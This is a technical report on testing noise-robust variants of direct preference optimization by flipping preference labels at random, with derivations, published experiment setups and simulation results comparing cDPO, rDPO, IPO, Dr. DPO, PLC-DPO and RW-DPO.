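# Testing noise-robust preference optimization with randomly flipped labels

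## How a flipped-label test of preference optimization works

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training, when the model can already produce fluent text and follow instructions. The model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training shifts the model towards the chosen response. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs with a single loss function, without a separate reward model.

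DPO treats every preference label as correct, but some are wrong. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many variants of DPO that are meant to tolerate wrong labels. Testing whether they do requires pairs whose labels are known to be wrong, which experimenters usually create by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. They then train a model with each method on the altered data and measure how much worse it becomes.

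### From a comparison to a loss

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. The model assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

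Equal rewards give a coin toss. A difference of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. With β near zero the best model puts all its probability on the highest-reward response; with a very large β it stays at the reference model. (β often goes by the name of temperature. It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature used when generating text.) The problem has an exact solution:

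$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remainder is the margin. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $s(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the amount by which training has raised or lowered its log-probability:

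$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the margin is then

$$m = \beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss on the pair is $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the label.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response has a log-probability of −192 under the reference model and −180 under the trained model, a log-ratio of 12. The rejected response has a log-probability of −210 under the reference model and −218 under the trained model, a log-ratio of −8. The margin is then 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2, the probability of the label is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. With β at 0.01, the same two models would have a margin of 0.2, a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.60. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the loss flattens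 out.

### What a flipped label does to the gradient

The random-flip model adds the assumption that each pair's label is reversed with the same probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of the pair's content. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume a rate below one half, because at one half the labels would carry no information. If the true margin of a pair is $d$, its label in the training set favours the better response with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)$.

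That expression includes two sources of chance. The first is the annotator, who under Bradley–Terry will sometimes pick the slightly worse of two close answers, and DPO already allows for this. The second is the flip, which is as likely to affect an obvious pair as a close one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also point out in *ROPO* that a separate rate for each direction of error would add nothing here, because the order of the two responses in a dataset is arbitrary.

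The damage a flip does depends on how far training has got. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each training step follows the bracket, which raises the probability of the response labelled chosen and lowers that of the other. The step is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. With correct labels this is sensible, because pairs the model already ranks correctly hardly count and pairs it ranks wrongly count most. Flipping the label reverses the sign of both the bracket and the margin, so the weight is large where the model had learned the right answer. For the pair above, the weight is 0.12 with the correct label and 0.88 with the flipped one, about seven times as much. Liang and colleagues single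 out this weighting as the way DPO amplifies noise.

At the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and correct and flipped labels both have weight one half. With 20% flips, the correct labels' total contribution is therefore four times that of the flipped ones. Once a pair reaches a margin of 2, correct labels contribute an average of 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.10 toward increasing the margin, while flipped labels contribute 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18 toward decreasing it. Flips thus hold margins down, increasingly so as the model learns.

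### The losses under test

The robust variants differ mainly in whether they apply one correction to all pairs, give less weight to pairs that look wrong, or reverse the labels of those pairs. Notation varies between papers, so the formulas below use ε for the flip rate and $m$ for the margin.

**Correcting all pairs alike.** Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell described in a 2023 note, smooths each label by an assumed flip rate:

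$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

cDPO's push on the margin is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is smaller than DPO's. It turns negative, and so reduces the margin, once the model gives the label a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.2, this happens above a margin of 1.39. Ordinary DPO has the same push when averaged over random flips of a correct label, so cDPO builds the expected flips into its target and does not cancel them. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the cDPO loss as an upper bound on the exact likelihood loss, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$.

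Their own proposal, robust DPO (rDPO), changes a sign and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the unflipped label. For the made-up pair at ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −0.54 with the correct label and 2.79 with the flipped one, and the weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is DPO's 0.13. The push under rDPO is $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is larger than DPO's on every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped pair therefore moves the model further in the wrong direction under rDPO than under DPO; the correction works only on average. The correction also leaves the loss with no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as the margin on a pair grows, and the push never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

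IPO, from Azar and colleagues (2023), was not designed around flipped labels and has no ε in it. Papers on noisy preferences use it as a baseline. It replaces the logistic loss with a square,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which does without the Bradley–Terry assumption and draws every margin towards one half, however clear the preference.

Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gives less weight to suspect pairs. Its loss is $-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')]$, where the average is over the training pairs and β′ is a new constant, 1 by default. In the gradient, each pair carries an extra weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell(m)/\beta')$, so a pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's preference counts for little. At the default, this weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)$,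 and for the made-up pair it exactly offsets the larger push of the flipped label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) groups Dr. DPO with cDPO and rDPO as methods that treat every comparison alike. That description does not fit the gradient, although Dr. DPO does apply one fixed rule to all pairs and estimates nothing separately for each.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, reshapes the push so that it rises with disagreement at first and then falls again when the model contradicts the label strongly:

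$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \alpha \ge 1$$

A larger α suppresses suspect pairs more. Between training rounds, ROPO also discards a set share of pairs, those with the highest losses, and samples new responses to make up for the lost information.

Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa and colleagues (2025), is another noise-robust method. Luo and colleagues describe its loss as redescending, which in statistics means that the influence of an outlying observation shrinks back towards zero. They add that the method can locate mislabelled pairs.

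The table gives the push on the made-up pair for the losses that have a simple formula. A positive push moves the model towards the label as given, so positive values in the last column are harmful.

| Method | Setting | Push, correct label (margin 2) | Push, flipped label (margin −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | ε = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | ε = 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
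| IPO | none | −3.00 | 5.00 |
| Dr. DPO | β′ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

IPO's numbers are on the scale of a squared loss, so only their signs and ratio can be compared with the other numbers. Dr. DPO's numbers are shown before dividing by the average weight of all the pairs, a step that scales both numbers equally.

**Reversing suspect pairs.** *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each pair three weights, one each for being clean, flipped or tied. It computes them from the margin, standardized by a running mean and standard deviation, and uses them to mix the ordinary loss $\ell(m)$, the reversed loss $\ell(-m)$ and a tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, that is smallest at a margin of zero. It then blends this mixture with plain DPO, weighting the mixture more heavily when one state clearly dominates. Because the method subtracts the running mean, a pair whose margin is positive but well below average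 can still be weighted towards "flipped".

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives every pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the label's probability as $w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$. A weight of 1 gives plain DPO, 0.5 makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for every pair that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. RW-DPO can reverse pairs only under some settings. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for their language-model runs, $w$ cannot fall below about 0.54, so the method can only down-weight pairs.

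PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both need informative margins, but all margins are zero at the start of training. Both methods therefore begin with ordinary DPO, which takes up the first 7% of updates in the RW-DPO runs.

### The two main datasets

Most of the flip experiments use one of two public datasets. One is Anthropic's helpful-harmless data (HH), about 170,000 dialogues between people and an automated assistant in which human annotators marked the better of two replies. Some tests use a variant called Golden HH.

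In UltraFeedback, an AI model, not a person, scored several responses to each prompt. Each pair consists of a higher-scoring response, labeled chosen, and a lower-scoring one, labeled rejected. The dataset includes the scores, so researchers can distinguish pairs with a wide gap from near ties. Cho and colleagues use the gaps this way to check their tie state.

Neither collection is free of errors to begin with. In this literature, "clean labels" means the labels supplied with the dataset, so the injected flips add to any existing errors. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by building their own data. They generate film reviews with a model, use a sentiment classifier as the true reward, keep only pairs whose rewards differ by more than 0.1, and then flip labels with probability 0.4. The clean labels in that experiment are correct by construction, but the task is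 much narrower.

### The test, step by step

The language-model experiment of Luo and colleagues follows the usual pattern and spells out each step.

The test starts with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference. The researchers randomly flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels and record which ones they flipped. No method has access to this record, which the researchers use only afterwards to check whether the pairs a method treated as unreliable were the flipped ones.

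Every method is then trained from the same starting model, with the pairs in the same order, β at 0.01 and two passes (epochs) through the data. The methods are given unequal information about the noise. cDPO and rDPO need an assumed flip rate and are given the true one, which a practitioner with real data would not have; Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the assumed rate by cross-validation. PLC-DPO runs with the preset its authors released. For RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues chose the threshold at which a pair counts as suspect by its validation loss in a single run at 20% flips, then kept it fixed.

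Each trained model then answers 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. In this test, its opponent is a model trained with ordinary DPO for equally long on the unflipped labels, which answers the same prompts. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B judges which of the two answers is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer, with ties counting one half, so 50% means that a model trained on corrupted labels did as well as DPO on unflipped ones.

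Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the sign of the trained model's margin agrees with the label. It takes less compute than the win rate because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Luo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report both measures. In the film-review experiment, the sentiment classifier that labelled the pairs also scores the output, so Chowdhury and colleagues report the mean reward without comparing the output to an opponent's.

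Two tests of the same loss can differ in their flip rates, β, the number of epochs, the opponent, the judge and the number of random seeds. Three published tests compare as follows:

| | Wu and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | HH | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
| Model | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Injected flips | 10% to 40% | 5% to 30% | 10% to 30% |
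| β | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Opponent | the dataset's chosen response | DPO on clean labels, one epoch | DPO on clean labels, two epochs |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Skywork reward model | Skywork reward model |

Luo and colleagues average their results over three seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws in a run. Cho and colleagues' main flip test scores a single run on the short, 80-question Vicuna set.

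## What theory and simulation say random flips do

With unlimited data, random flips would weaken DPO's preferences but wouldn't change how it ranks any two responses. Real datasets are finite and usually have one label per pair, so a large model can also learn the individual wrong labels. Lowering β would compensate for the weakened preferences, but limiting how much the model learns from wrong labels calls for a higher β or shorter training, so theory doesn't settle how to run DPO on noisy data.

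### The optimum with unlimited data

Take a pair with true margin $d$, and write $p = \sigma(d)$ for the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. With flips at rate ε, that response carries the chosen label with probability

$$q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Suppose the dataset held endless independent labels for this pair and the model could set the pair's margin $m$ freely. The average DPO loss would be $q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m)$, whose slope in $m$ is $\sigma(m) - q$. The loss is lowest where the model's probability matches the observed one:

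$$m = \operatorname{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Without flips the same argument gives $\operatorname{logit}(p)$, which is $d$.

As long as ε is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the better response still ranks first. But the margin shrinks. When $d$ is close to zero, $\operatorname{logit}(q)$ is approximately $(1-2\varepsilon)\,d$, so a small margin loses about 40% of its size at ε = 0.2. Large margins lose a larger share, because $q$ never exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, which limits the margin to $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

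For a true margin of 2 at this flip rate, $p$ is 0.881 and $q$ is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.728. DPO's best margin is then log(0.728/0.272), or about 0.99, which is about half the true margin.

cDPO makes this worse. On average, smoothing the labels by an assumed rate of 0.2 has the same effect as flipping them a second time. The target probability falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.728 = 0.637, and the margin to 0.56. Two rounds of flips at 0.2 amount to one round at 0.32. Under rDPO, the average loss equals the loss on unflipped labels, so the best margin is the true one, 2.

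| True margin | Probability without flips | Probability with 20% flips | DPO margin | cDPO margin | rDPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |

The values in the rDPO column assume that rDPO is given the correct flip rate. With an assumed rate ε′, rDPO's target probability is $(q-\varepsilon')/(1-2\varepsilon')$. For the pair with true margin 2, an assumed rate of 0.1 gives a margin of 1.30, which still improves on DPO. An assumed rate of 0.3 gives a target of 1.07, which no margin can reach, so the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Any overestimate has this effect on pairs with a large enough true margin, so guessing too high is riskier than guessing too low.

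The exact likelihood loss, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$, also has its minimum at the true margin if ε is right. Its average over flips differs from the DPO loss on correct labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues reject it as biased, but this difference in value doesn't move the minimum. It has a practical advantage over rDPO because the loss on a single contradicted label never exceeds $-\log\varepsilon$, or 1.61 at ε = 0.2.

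The derivation assumes that the model can fit each margin separately, which is possible when each prompt has only two responses. With three responses, the margins have to add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. Random flips shrink these margins to 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, but the first two sum to 1.98, not 1.32. The best DPO fit is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs.

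The shrinkage affects what the model writes, because the difference in log-ratios between two responses is the margin divided by β. With β at 0.1, a true margin of 2 should produce a log-ratio difference of 20, but DPO on flipped labels produces 9.9. The model therefore stays closer to the reference model than it should at that β. Preference accuracy doesn't detect this because it depends only on the sign of the margin.

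### When a lower β undoes the shrinkage

For IPO the repair is exact. Its average loss on the pair is $q(m-\tfrac12)^2 + (1-q)(m+\tfrac12)^2$, and setting the slope to zero gives

$$m = q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

Flips multiply every IPO margin by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$. The difference in log-ratios is the margin divided by β, so multiplying β by $1-2\varepsilon$ cancels the factor. At ε = 0.2, IPO with β = 0.06 on flipped labels has the same optimum as IPO with β = 0.1 on correct labels.

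This equivalence extends beyond the optimum. Let $\Delta = s(y_1) - s(y_2)$ be the difference in log-ratios, so $m = \beta\Delta$. Expanding the squares gives an average loss of $\beta^2\Delta^2 - (1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)\beta\Delta + \tfrac14$. Replacing β by $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$ yields $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the loss without flips, plus the constant $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The loss with flips at $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta$ therefore ranks all models in the same order as the loss without flips at β, including models whose margins cannot be set independently. A flip test that holds IPO's β fixed will attribute some of the effect of an unsuitable β to noise.

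DPO has no such factor. Lowering its β can nearly correct the small margins, but it leaves the largest ones too small. At ε = 0.2, multiplying β by 0.6 has the same effect on the log-ratios as dividing the shrunken margins in the table by 0.6. A true margin of 0.5 is then recovered as 0.49, 1 as 0.95, 2 as 1.64, and 4 as 2.20. Lowering β further, to about 49% of its original value, would correct the margin of 2, but the margin of 0.5 would overshoot to 0.60 and the margin of 4 would still reach only 2.68.

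### One label per pair

Each pair in a real dataset usually has a single label, so flips can average out only across pairs that resemble each other. DPO's loss on that label keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. With enough training steps, a model with enough capacity to treat pairs separately will push the margin of a flipped pair as far in the wrong direction as it pushes the others in the right one. The correct ranking survived in the derivation above, but this model ranks the flipped pairs incorrectly, and the error can spread to similar prompts.

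A larger β limits how far the model moves from the reference model to fit a flipped label. To give the flipped label a probability of 90%, the model needs a margin of 2.2 in the wrong direction, which takes a log-ratio difference of 22 when β is 0.1 and 220 when β is 0.01. With the larger β, DPO therefore stops pushing on the pair after a much smaller departure from the reference model. Stopping training early also limits the departure. IPO pulls a flipped pair to a margin of −½ and no further.

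rDPO offers less protection here than its unbiasedness might suggest. Its loss on a pair takes one of two values, depending on whether the label is flipped, and these lie $|m|/(1-2\varepsilon)$ apart. The standard deviation over flips is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|$$

At a margin of 2, random flips give the robust DPO loss a standard deviation of 1.3 when 20% of labels are flipped and 4.9 when 40% are, compared with 0.8 and 0.98 for plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance stays below a constant, but their result is for the loss before it is divided by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This division inflates the variance at high flip rates.

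At the very beginning of training, correct and flipped labels still have equal weight, so the average gradient is exactly $1-2\varepsilon$ times the gradient on correct labels, and its direction is unchanged. With 20% flips, the first steps resemble steps on correct data at 60% of the learning rate, with added random variation.

### Bounds on the error

The formal guarantees differ in what they assume about the model and in what they count as success. Chowdhury and colleagues study rDPO for log-linear policies, in which the unnormalized log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of $k$ fixed features. With $n$ pairs and a known flip rate, the distance between the fitted and the true parameters is, with high probability,

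$$\big\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\big\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{h\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the smallest slope of σ over the margins the model can produce. The result requires that the parameters be bounded and that the pairs vary in every feature direction. If the reference model also covers the feature space, the shortfall in reward has a bound of the same form.

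Since the error shrinks with the square root of $n$, the number of pairs needed to reach a given accuracy grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. With 10% of labels flipped, it takes 1.6 times as many pairs as with correct labels. It takes 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

This upper bound covers only rDPO's error, but the two methods can be compared using the population optimum. As the data grow, DPO's parameter error stops falling because the shrinkage remains, while rDPO's goes to zero. With unlimited data, the two methods rank two responses the same way. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because the bound has an extra term that more data do not remove. The bound also grows without limit as β approaches zero or becomes very large. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that β needs tuning, though the bound is too loose to be used to choose a value.

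Symmetric losses need no estimate of the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose replacing DPO's logistic loss with one for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$. The sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$ qualifies, with $K = 1$. If $R$ is a model's average loss on correct labels, its average on flipped ones is

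$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\,(K - R) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon K$$

If one model has a lower loss than another on correct labels, it also has a lower loss on flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues also prove that a model will earn more reward than the reference model if its margins rank all responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume that the better response wins more than half the time, that every pair of responses can occur, and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

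Beating the reference model is a modest standard. DPO meets it too, since its optimum under random flips preserves the order when each margin is free. Symmetric losses also have the drawback that the model learns which response is better but not by how much. On a pair with $q$ above one half, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite and only the length of training determines how far the model moves from the reference. The same is true of Dr. DPO at its default setting, because its loss is the negative log of the average of $\sigma(m)$, and when the average runs over the whole dataset, the model that minimizes it also minimizes the sigmoid loss.

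Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to asymmetric noise, where the chance of a flip depends on whether the first or the second response is better. Like Liang and colleagues, they argue that separate rates add nothing, and they replace the two with their weighted average. This works when the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The argument is less secure for their motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality, because pairs where GPT-4's answer is better contain different text from pairs where it is worse. A higher flip rate in one group lowers that group's weight in the loss, which can change which model minimises the loss.

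Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, as language model training usually does. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant with a hinge loss, all without noise correction. It assumes that the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters of directions, each with a different token as the correct response. The parameter γ measures how tightly clustered the representations are around each centre, and the centres must be far enough apart. Training must end while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

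Under these conditions the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,\gamma^2}{5\,(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for a constant $c$ and representations with $k$ dimensions. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It appears in the condition for the bound to hold, which is that ε stays below one half by a gap of order $\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where $N$ is the number of training pairs. Plain DPO can thus rank new pairs almost perfectly at high flip rates if the clusters are tight and the data plentiful. Loose clusters need many more pairs, at least of order $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$ up to logarithmic factors. With 512 dimensions the exponent is −34 at γ = 1 but only −0.75 at γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees very little.

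Im and Li check the theorem on artificial clusters in 512 dimensions, training a linear model for ten epochs and averaging over 100 runs. Accuracy hardly falls at first when the clusters are tight, and it drops roughly linearly as ε approaches one half. They then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on two traits from Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements for and against each trait. The mean representations are 18.3 apart for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 apart for desire to remove safety precautions. Under all three losses, accuracy holds up to a higher flip rate on the better-separated trait. The instruction-tuned version separates both traits more widely and tolerates more noise, while a 3B model separates them less and tolerates less.

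These results support the idea that flips do little harm to ranking when preferences are easy to tell apart. However, the results come from tasks with two clearly defined answers, scored by accuracy. Choosing between two long replies to an open question may more closely resemble the loose clusters. The theorem also does not cover the quality of generated text.

### Why early stopping helps

The case for stopping training early predates DPO. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, study neural networks with many more parameters than training examples, which can fit any set of labels. They assume that the inputs have a particular structure, which they call a rich dataset model, and that a constant fraction of the labels is wrong. In the first few iterations, while the parameters remain close to their starting values,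 gradient descent fits essentially only the correct labels. Fitting the wrong ones requires moving the parameters far from those values, which takes many more iterations.

An intuitive reason is that correct labels on similar examples push the parameters in the same direction, while random errors mostly cancel. DPO starts in a good position for this, with zero margins and an average gradient that points the right way. But the theorem is about classifiers on structured data, and it can't be used to calculate how many steps to take when fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

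Recovering the true preferences is slightly different from ignoring the wrong labels. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) studies shallow networks trained with the same logistic loss as DPO, on labels that may be inherently uncertain. With enough data and a suitable stopping time, the network's predicted probabilities come arbitrarily close to the true label probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model with more parameters than data points. Early-stopped training gives probabilities that approach the correct ones, while a model that fits every noisy label risks overfitting and poor probabilities.

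In a dataset with random flips, the probability of a label is $q$, not $p$. Early stopping of this kind therefore leads DPO towards $\operatorname{logit}(q)$, the shrunken margin from the start of this section. It removes the damage from memorized flips but leaves the shrinkage, some of which a lower β can then repair. This suggests tuning β and the stopping point together, since a β that looks harmful after long training may be better after short training. Experiments later in this report vary both.

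### Simulations with a known answer

Luo and colleagues test the losses on simulated data with known true preferences. Each comparison has a vector of features, and its true margin is the product of that vector and a fixed parameter vector $\theta^*$. They generate 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with 10 or 50 features and three levels of signal strength, which makes 12 settings, and repeat each setting 100 times at every flip rate from 0% to 40%. A fifth of the comparisons keep their correct labels and serve as a validation set, which they use to choose the tuning constant for each method that has one.

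They measure relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true vectors divided by the true vector's length, and direction error, which is the angle between the two vectors in radians. In a linear model, only the vector's direction affects which response ranks higher, but relative error also includes errors in length.

The table averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, except in the column without flips. "Correct labels" is a fit to the data before flipping. "Exact likelihood" is the loss discussed above, which goes back to the statistician Copas in 1988.

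| Method | Relative error, no flips | Relative error, random flips | Direction error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Direction error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.311 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
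| PLC-DPO | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

Under random flips, RW-DPO reduces relative error from DPO's 0.632 to 0.381. No method improves much on DPO's directional error of 0.383, and all the methods tested have directional errors between 0.374 and 0.391.

The derivation predicts this pattern. Random flips do not depend on the features, so the probability of a label still depends on the features only through the true margin. Because the features in this design are Gaussian, a classical result on misspecified regression implies that, with unlimited data, the logistic fit has exactly the right direction and only its length is wrong. The flips multiply margins by at most $1-2\varepsilon$, so the relative error with unlimited data must be at least $2\varepsilon$. DPO's measured errors of 0.36, 0.56, 0.73 and 0.87 at flip rates of 10%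 to 40% all exceed that bound. cDPO does worse than DPO at each of these rates, as expected if it shrinks margins a second time.

Random flips harm the direction in finite samples. The average angle is 0.150 radians, or about 9 degrees, with correct labels and about 22 degrees with random flips for every method. The flips destroy information about the direction that no choice of loss can recover. If language models behaved like this, preference accuracy under random flips would barely differ between the robust losses and DPO.

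Much of the gain in relative error may also come simply from changing the length of the fitted vector. All the robust methods have a constant that Luo and colleagues tune on correct labels, and for several of them this constant changes that length. DPO has no such constant in the simulation. For a vector at angle $a$ from the truth, the smallest relative error that rescaling can achieve is $\sin a$. The sine of DPO's average angle is 0.374, and because the sine curve bends downwards, the average of this smallest error over replicates is at most 0.374. DPO with an ideal rescaling would therefore match or slightly beat RW-DPO's 0.381. A rescaling estimated from data would do somewhat worse, but the comparison still shows how much of the advantage comes from a single scale factor. In DPO on a language model, β has a similar role.

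The simulation also shows that correcting for flips that did not happen increases error. With no flips, the relative error is 0.162 for DPO, 0.445 for rDPO and 0.311 for the exact likelihood. RW-DPO comes close to DPO at 0.178 because it leaves most comparisons at full weight.

Feature-dependent flips are harder to correct. Luo and colleagues make flips more likely along a feature direction unrelated to the true preference, to mimic an annotator with an irrelevant bias. With Gaussian features, DPO still finds the right direction on average. With skewed features, the bias shifts the learned direction away from the true one, and here a robust loss can improve the ranking itself. RW-DPO reduces the direction error from 0.591 to 0.566, while rDPO, which applies the same correction to every pair, does not reduce it (0.592).

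The improvement is small compared with the 0.153 that correct labels give, and it is concentrated at low flip rates. RW-DPO's angle is 0.242 against DPO's 0.277 at 10% flips, and 0.376 against 0.424 at 20%. At 40%, both methods are off by more than 58 degrees. Even under these flips, an ideal rescaling would reduce DPO's relative error to 0.534 or less, close to RW-DPO's 0.526.

These conditions are favourable for the robust methods because the model has the correct form and a fifth of the data comes with correct labels for tuning. Someone with that many correct labels could also train on them.

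### What one annotation can reveal

Methods that reverse or down-weight individual pairs have to tell a flip from an honest disagreement, where the annotator really preferred the worse response. A single label looks the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues work out the resulting limit. Suppose one knows the true margin $d$ and considers a flip and no flip equally likely beforehand. The best possible rule then misclassifies the label with probability

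$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 38% at a margin of 0.5, 12% at a margin of 2 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. A trained model has only an estimate of $d$, so it will do worse.

At realistic flip rates the evidence needs to be stronger. If a label contradicts the true preference, the odds that it was flipped are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{|d|}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped and a label contradicts the true preference, the probability that it was flipped is 40% at a margin of 1, so an honest disagreement is more likely. At a margin of 2, the probability is 65%. The two explanations are equally likely at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is also the largest margin that DPO can reach in the population optimum. Some flips can't be detected from the label because the annotator picked the worse response and the flip reversed that choice, which makes the label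 agree with the true preference.

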